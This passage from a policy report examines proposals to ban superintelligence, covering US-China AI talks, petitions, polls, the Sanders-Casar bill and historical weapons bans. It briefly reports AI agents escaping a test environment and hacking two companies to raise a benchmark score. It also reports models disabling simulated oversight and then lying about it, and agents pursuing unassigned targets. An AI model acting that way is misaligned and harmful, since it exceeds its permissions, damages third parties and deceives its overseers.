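- **Early rewards:** The treaty could offer China market access, senior positions in joint projects and a share of the profits from safe AGI from the start, before it had reason to leave.

Most of these measures would help Beijing control its provinces and companies. They would not stop Beijing itself from cheating, and stronger Party control might make cheating easier to hide. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by putting American inspectors inside declared Chinese sites, so it relies less on Chinese regulators. China could still veto inspections of undeclared sites.

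The critic suggests that the United States and its AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China, and warns that assuming China would cheat could ruin negotiations before they began.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026, but neither government has proposed a ban. During President Trump's visit to China in May, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

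The United States and China put more in writing when President Xi visited Washington in September. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting in November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

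The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) makes nearly the same commitments but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the name does not mean the talks are closer to a ban. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese list uses only "AI".

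Neither statement defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a government would have to report, for example, a model copying itself out of a company's laboratory, or only events that had already harmed the other country.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general. Xinhua's Russian version also reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It does not present this as a joint commitment.

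Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He and Xi still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Given how Trump uses the word, they may have been talking about AI in general.

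The most specific result emerged the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

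Compared with the stages in Appendix C, the two countries have made a partial start on the first two:

| Step in Appendix C | What the governments had announced by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint promises not to use AI for certain purposes | Human involvement in military decisions, but only in Bessent's remarks |
| Secure communication between officials | A written agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |
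| Yearly disclosure of important AI systems | Nothing |
| Notice before large training runs | Nothing |
| Joint tests of verification | Nothing |
| Limits on training, chips or research | Nothing |

The steps they have taken are also the easiest, since neither requires a company to change what it trains. A working channel could still help, because a government that saw signs of a dangerous project could use it to ask about the project before considering anything like Article XII.

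Competition over chips continues. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions on AI chips as a test of the improved relationship with China, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over export controls remains unresolved. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a treaty open to all countries very unlikely while he is in office. A deal with China alone might appeal to him more, but it would still require the United States to regulate its own AI companies, and his administration has ruled out even licensing them.

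## Who has signed calls for a ban, and what did they sign?

Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a ban that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. Its backers agree on little else in politics, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a ban. In 2026 a wider American coalition repeated the demand, while staff and leaders of AI companies asked instead for a way to slow down.

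### One sentence with two conditions

The statement is a single sentence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. A government could keep the ban even after both conditions are met, because the sentence only rules out lifting it earlier.

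The Future of Life Institute's preamble uses the familiar definition of superintelligence as AI that beats people at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and writing but was poor at long-term planning might therefore be banned under the release's definition but not under the preamble's.

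The sentence leaves almost everything else to later negotiation. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. If four in five AI researchers thought a design was safe but Hinton and Bengio did not, a company could claim broad consensus and its critics could deny it. Many of the experts also work for companies that would profit from a finding that the design is safe. Public support could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, in one country or in all of them. The signatories also did not choose between a national law and a treaty, or specify any compute limit, inspections or penalties.

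The signatories disagree on whether they signed a ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same release that experts "want to ban it". Bengio described what scientists must work out to advance safely towards superintelligence, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". If scientists reached a consensus, Bengio might want to lift the prohibition and Moore to keep it.

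### Who signed, and who did not

The list of signatories grew fastest at the start. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported more than 800 names at the launch. Soon afterwards, the Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reported almost 65,000.

By July 2026 the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a version of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, another page on the Future of Life Institute's site had shown 134,015. The two totals may measure different things, and the lower one is safer to use. The institute checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names it publishes.

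The mix of names is more unusual than the number. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no open letter about AI safety had ever attracted a broader group. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed the same one-sentence statement as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. So did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Religious signatories include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals. Prince Harry, Stephen Fry and Kate Bush signed too. The newsletter counted eight Nobel laureates, up from five at the launch.

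Andrew Yao, who helped draw red lines for AI in Beijing in 2024, also signed. His signature is evidence that some leading Chinese scientists support the idea, but it is little evidence of what China's government would accept.

The heads of the biggest American AI companies are missing from the signatories. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to sign, since all three had said they would slow down if they could or wished for more time. The institute does not name Sam Altman among the executives who signed either. Its newsletter lists Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

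Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had been willing to sign the 2023 statement on extinction, and Musk had signed that year's pause letter. A chief executive can say "I would slow down if everyone else did" without giving anything up. Under the 2025 statement, companies would need the agreement of scientists and the public before they could build superintelligence.

### Is the statement too vague to judge?

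Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* collects the October 2025 argument over the statement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He thought an actual policy based on the sentence "would not feel nice to sign". Stopping every country would take global coordination, and he feared the organisation in charge would have almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then at the White House, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

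Ball added that he would have kept quiet if the statement had been that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research would continue in the meantime. This is a real difficulty. To test whether a method of controlling AI still works on a model far more capable than today's, researchers would have to train that model first, and it is unclear from the statement whether they may. The international laboratories in the 2023 drafts were one answer, but they would concentrate power in the way Ball fears.

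The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal before they agree on how to reach it. Many politicians, he argued, may privately oppose a race to superintelligence but stay silent because they think they are alone. A public list of names shows them that others agree, and they can then argue about methods. Alexander also asked why even the policy Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing.

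Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to end child labour, which people made without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 settled the definition for most textile mills by setting a minimum age of nine, and inspectors could see who was working. An inspector could not tell by looking at a half-trained model whether it would become superintelligent. The comparison supports making the demand early, but it gives no reason to expect the details to be as easy to settle.

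Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed, was surprised by Ball's objection because he assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. A reader of Mowshowitz's post saw them as a trap, asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both, and expected the result to be a ban on AI more or less forever. That objection is stronger against the second condition than the first, because regulators already demand evidence of safety before a company can sell a drug or an aircraft, but inventors have rarely had to win over the public before building anything.

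Mowshowitz, who signed, reads the sentence as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, so ordinary AI development would continue. He pointed out that Krishnan did not expect even AGI soon, in which case the prohibition would stop nothing for years. He had also learned from the 2023 pause letter, which he first welcomed but later regretted because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI.

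Even on the narrow reading, the prohibition would now restrict more than it would have then. If AI that automates AI research could lead directly to superintelligence, the prohibition would cover some of the work that leading companies are already doing.

The short text did what Alexander wanted, since Rice or Bannon, and probably both, would have refused to sign a longer one. But a legislator cannot treat 71,390 signatures as support for a particular law, because a signer may be appalled by the MIRI draft's limits on research or think them too weak.

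### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The coalition's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much longer. Its 33 principles cover subjects including addictive chatbots, monopolies and legal rights for AI. Coalition members wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026, according to the institute's March announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

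One principle repeats the prohibition on superintelligence but slightly changes the first condition. Scientists would have to agree that it "can" be done safely, whereas the 2025 statement requires agreement that it "will" be. The new wording is easier to satisfy, because the declaration's condition would hold even if researchers found a safe method that a company in a hurry would not use.

Another of the declaration's principles goes beyond the statement by prohibiting AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This would allow the coding assistants that AI companies use, because people direct them, but it would forbid a fully automated research loop. The word "designed" leaves a gap, since a model can develop an unintended ability in training. The declaration also calls for independent review of highly autonomous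 systems before anyone develops them, and for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

The longer list added organisations that had other reasons to worry about AI. Among them are the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. ControlAI, PauseAI, Miotti and Aguirre are also on the list. A union that joined to protect its members' jobs has now endorsed a ban on superintelligence, which could help in Congress, but the ban may not be the principle it would fight for. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that some of the provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

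### What people inside the companies asked for

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might have to "pace" AI development to give society time to prepare.

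A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon run itself and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to stop, or to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

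By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei's and those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

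| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are small, though Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. He noticed almost nobody from Musk's xAI.

Ball signed this letter. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He also wrote that an arrangement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. That is much smaller than the global body he had warned about nine months earlier.

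Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the letter for "softpedaling". He argued that if some experts gave a bridge a 2–20% chance of collapse and others gave it more than 90%, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that the "security measures" in the letter could contain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate and had won more signatures. The wording did attract people with quite different aims. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wants the world to have the option of "an indefinite ban on AI development", while a colleague who signed promised to make sure that nobody pauses forever.

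The letter could still help those who want a ban. Whether governments wanted to slow AI down or stop it, they would need a way to count chips and detect hidden training runs, and they have not yet built one.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face involved a large group of agents that pursued targets nobody had given them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within two days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

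His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to allow this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

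Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling powerful AI from the simple models of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more about what can go wrong from current models, so he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers Ball's worry about research under a ban, but it is also an argument for always having a more capable model to study.

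Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks it can be built safely. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even with a 90-day wait, a company could go through about four such models a year.

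The plan and the statement differ most on who must be convinced. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so development continues unless the company changes its mind. Under the statement, development would wait until scientists and the public were convinced that it should proceed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed law, including Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter rules. He objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set an example, because other companies copy its race to superintelligence as well as its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

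Some supporters of the prohibition have also backed smaller steps. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists who want an international AI regulator, according to Nichols (2026). When world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by online video makers such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". This is more than the companies' employees requested in July but less than a ban. The video makers advertise more than 300 million subscribers, but that figure measures their audience, not how many people have signed.

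## Do the public and legislators support a ban?

Most Americans worry about AI and think it is developing too fast. It is harder to know how many want to ban superintelligence, because the main poll on that question came from a group that campaigns for a ban. In Congress, a bill to ban superintelligence has prominent sponsors but is unlikely to pass.

### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults three days before it published the Statement on Superintelligence. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed them online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They then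 gave their view of how it should be developed:

- Never: 30%
- Only after it is shown to be safe and controllable: about 34%
- Through normal business processes: about 11%
- As quickly as possible: 5%

The other 20% were unsure or gave answers that the firm classed as ambiguous.

The headline figure of 64% in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines the first two groups. The institute also reports that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In the press release by Hardin, Max Tegmark restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes people who were unsure and people who would leave development to normal business processes, which is arguably also the status quo, so the 64% is a fairer measure of opposition.

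People were slightly less cautious about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. In total, 57% wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never build it, including only 17% who chose never.

The poll also asked about several policies separately. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% must have supported both. The two policies are compatible, but the figures do not show which one these people would choose if Congress offered only one. Some respondents who work in AI gave answers that are harder to reconcile. Heavily regulated development was this group's most popular option, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

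### Worry, slowing down and banning

Independent polls give better evidence of public worry about AI and views on its pace than of support for a ban. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys, and in each one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers fears about human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

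| Poll of American adults | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 2026, 3,488 people | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in the middle |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 2026, 2,545 people | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |
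| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 people | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 people | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once proven safe |

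The Pew, Ipsos and Quinnipiac questions in the table measure worry. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Quinnipiac's total of 73% includes people who are only somewhat concerned, and they may not support a ban.

AP-NORC's question is closer to policy, although people who think AI is moving too fast may not want a law to slow it. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This weakens the political case against a slowdown, since President Trump's main argument against one is that China would gain an advantage.

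CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not stop it. This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's result, because a person could want better chatbots to arrive slowly and superintelligence never to arrive, which is roughly what many of the proposals recommend. But someone who wants slower progress does not necessarily support a ban.

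### How much do the answers depend on the question?

In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research and found 51% in favour and 25% against. YouGov had found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on how it described the pause. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain its lower figure.

A sponsor can also influence answers through what people read before the questions. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, which other researchers dispute. But the description also mentioned "enormous benefits", and respondents rated six possible benefits as well as six risks. Of those polled, 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66%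 thought possible extinction was a good reason not to.

Sampling is another concern. Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and found 3%. Bryson Gillette says it selected respondents at random, but does not explain in its note on methods how people joined the panel it used.

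The institute highlights the finding that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% wanted to delay superhuman AI or never build it, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. However, the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things will probably be more worried, so the quiz partly measures worry. People who called themselves experts or often used AI were more open to letting companies decide.

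Most people have also not had to think hard about a ban. About half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had often thought about AI's long-term effects. Data centres are a more familiar issue and became prominent in the 2026 midterm campaigns. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) shows that opposition to them is widespread, but someone who objects to a data centre next door might be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere. A computer scientist at Quinnipiac observed that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Stricter rules on misuse might satisfy them without a ban.

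Pollsters could test how strong this support is by asking whether people would still want an American ban if China refused to join, or if the ban delayed a cancer drug by five years. The share who said yes would be much more useful to a legislator than the 64% figure.

Politicians may also find it harder to keep the issue bipartisan. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a gap opening between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The share of liberals has since risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed.

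### Opinion and politics outside the United States

A treaty would need support in countries where people like AI more. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. These results suggest that governments in many countries face less public pressure to act, but they do not measure opposition to a ban, since someone who enjoys using a chatbot may not want superintelligence.

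By December 2025, more than 100 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament had supported a ControlAI statement warning that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. The statement asks the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban. A member who wants only mandatory safety tests could sign it, so the signatures suggest that these members take the danger seriously but don't show that they would vote for ControlAI's full plan.

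### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced his bill on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September with Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

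The word "match" makes the first definition much broader than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. It would cover AGI and perhaps weaker systems, because a system would only have to match humans on a broad range of tasks, not all of them. The summary also does not specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, Astra probably already met the definition.

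News reports and Sanders' office have described the ban more narrowly. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from his office that refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". A voter who heard only that description might support the bill without realising that it would permanently ban AI that merely equals people.

The bill's other main provisions are:

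- **Pause:** Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for safety and for reviewing models.
- **Department of Artificial Intelligence:** This cabinet-level department, with a board of expert advisers, would monitor leading models from development onwards. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.
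- **Approval:** Companies would submit plans before developing advanced AI and would need final approval before releasing it to the public.
- **Penalties:** People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.
- **Other countries:** The United States would pursue international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to help prevent it elsewhere.

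The pause has no fixed length, so a president could prolong it by being slow to set up the department or end it quickly with weak rules. The permanent ban would not depend on the department finishing its rules or on any agreement from China.

Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address the concern that Chinese companies would continue while American ones stopped.

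### Would the bill ban AI already in use?

The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason, which counts six of these traits, objects that leading models already have some of them. The table compares five of the traits with evidence about current AI.

| Trait | Does current AI have it? |
|---|---|
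| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably. The sponsors say current models can automate research, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI |
| Can get around restrictions to hack computers | Yes. The sponsors say so, and OpenAI's agents hacked at least two companies in 2026 |
| Can deceive people | Probably. In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it |
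| Can modify its own functions | Perhaps, if this includes the software around a model, which some agents can edit |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Disputed, because doing well on a knowledge test does not prove that a model could help a novice |

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. On a literal reading, an investor in a company with a model that could hack might be breaking the law.

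Reason's objection is largely correct, because the sponsors attributed two of the banned traits to today's models when they introduced the bill. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but his assurance concerns only the pause, not the separate ban on precursor traits. A program that only finds tumours would fall under neither the pause nor the ban, but a general chatbot that helps doctors might fall under at least one.

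According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by training it not to hack or deceive. However, developers cannot yet remove such abilities reliably.

The sponsors may also want to ban some current models, since they cited those models' abilities as a reason for the bill. If so, the dispute would be about whether today's leading AI is dangerous enough to prohibit, and better drafting would not resolve it. If they want to stop only future systems, they could limit the ban to AI that substantially exceeds human abilities, or exempt existing models as the MIRI draft does. They could also ban using AI to automate research, instead of banning every model capable of it.

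### Who supports the bill?

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The leaders of both companies want to slow AI down but have not endorsed a ban.

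Some groups that share the sponsors' fears have withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He has called instead for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

The bill is before the Senate as S. 5493. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on even modest AI rules, and Trump has resisted closer oversight. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar also wants the next Congress to consider his narrower ban on self-improving AI.

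The Future of Life Institute's poll is only limited evidence that the public supports the bill. The bill's ban is permanent, but only 30% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed. For expert-level AI, which the bill would probably also ban, the figure was 17%. Many of those who wanted to wait for proof of safety might still prefer this bill to no law, but the poll did not include that choice.

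Other legislators would let companies keep developing powerful AI under supervision. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and thorough testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). These proposals are closer to the policy with the broadest support in the polls, independent safety standards for AI companies, which Quinnipiac found 86% of Americans favour. People can support such standards whether or not they want to ban superintelligence.

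## Have governments banned technologies before they were built?

Governments have banned several technologies before anyone put them to serious use, and most of those bans have held. But few of the technologies looked very valuable at the time, and the treaties on weapons mainly forbid using or deploying them, not developing them. A ban on superintelligence would also have to stop development, because the system could become dangerous before anyone deployed it.

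*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to control weapons, from ancient India to the war in Ukraine. It concludes that a ban's chances of success depend on whether governments want it and whether it is feasible. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. A ban is more feasible if it draws a clear line, if countries can see whether others are complying, and if only a few countries need to agree.

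Early bans differ from treaties such as START, which limited nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union already had. The distinction is not always clear, because crude versions of some technologies existed when governments banned them.

### The Hague bans of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. The International Committee of the Red Cross publishes the text as *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*. Armies had already used balloons on a small scale, but the ban, agreed four years before the first aeroplane flew, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". Delegates feared attacks on undefended cities, though nobody knew how useful such attacks would be.

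Compliance was easy to check, because a country cannot bomb a city in secret. But the ban applied only in wars between countries that had accepted it, and it stopped applying as soon as any other country joined either side.

The 1899 Hague declaration against dropping projectiles from balloons expired in September 1905. By the time governments met again in 1907, progress in flying had made the great powers more cautious about giving up attacks from the air, according to the legal database lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Of those powers, only Britain and the United States ratified a renewal. Soon after war broke out in 1914, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 78 air raids on Britain.

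The fixed term meant governments had to decide whether to renew the ban just as the technology was becoming useful. A temporary pause on AI could have the same problem, since by the time it ended, countries would know much more about what they were giving up.

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915, German soldiers at Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. Germany argued that this was legal because the ban covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth think early bans work better when they focus on a weapon's purpose, because governments cannot predict the technical details.

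If a treaty only capped compute, a company that found a way to build superintelligence with little compute could make the same argument as Germany. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues closes this loophole by banning superintelligence however a developer builds it.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The blast damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025). Governments had therefore clearly seen the danger before they agreed on a ban.

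President Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed banning weapons in space. They worried that foreign inspectors would learn about secret American spy satellites and that the inspectors' equipment could not reliably detect a small warhead. Kennedy overruled them and accepted a ban without inspections. Soviet officials had also been wary of inspections, and the two countries quickly agreed on a United Nations resolution in 1963.

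The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the ban binding. It forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. Governments had little reason to put weapons there, since missiles launched from the ground could already reach their targets.

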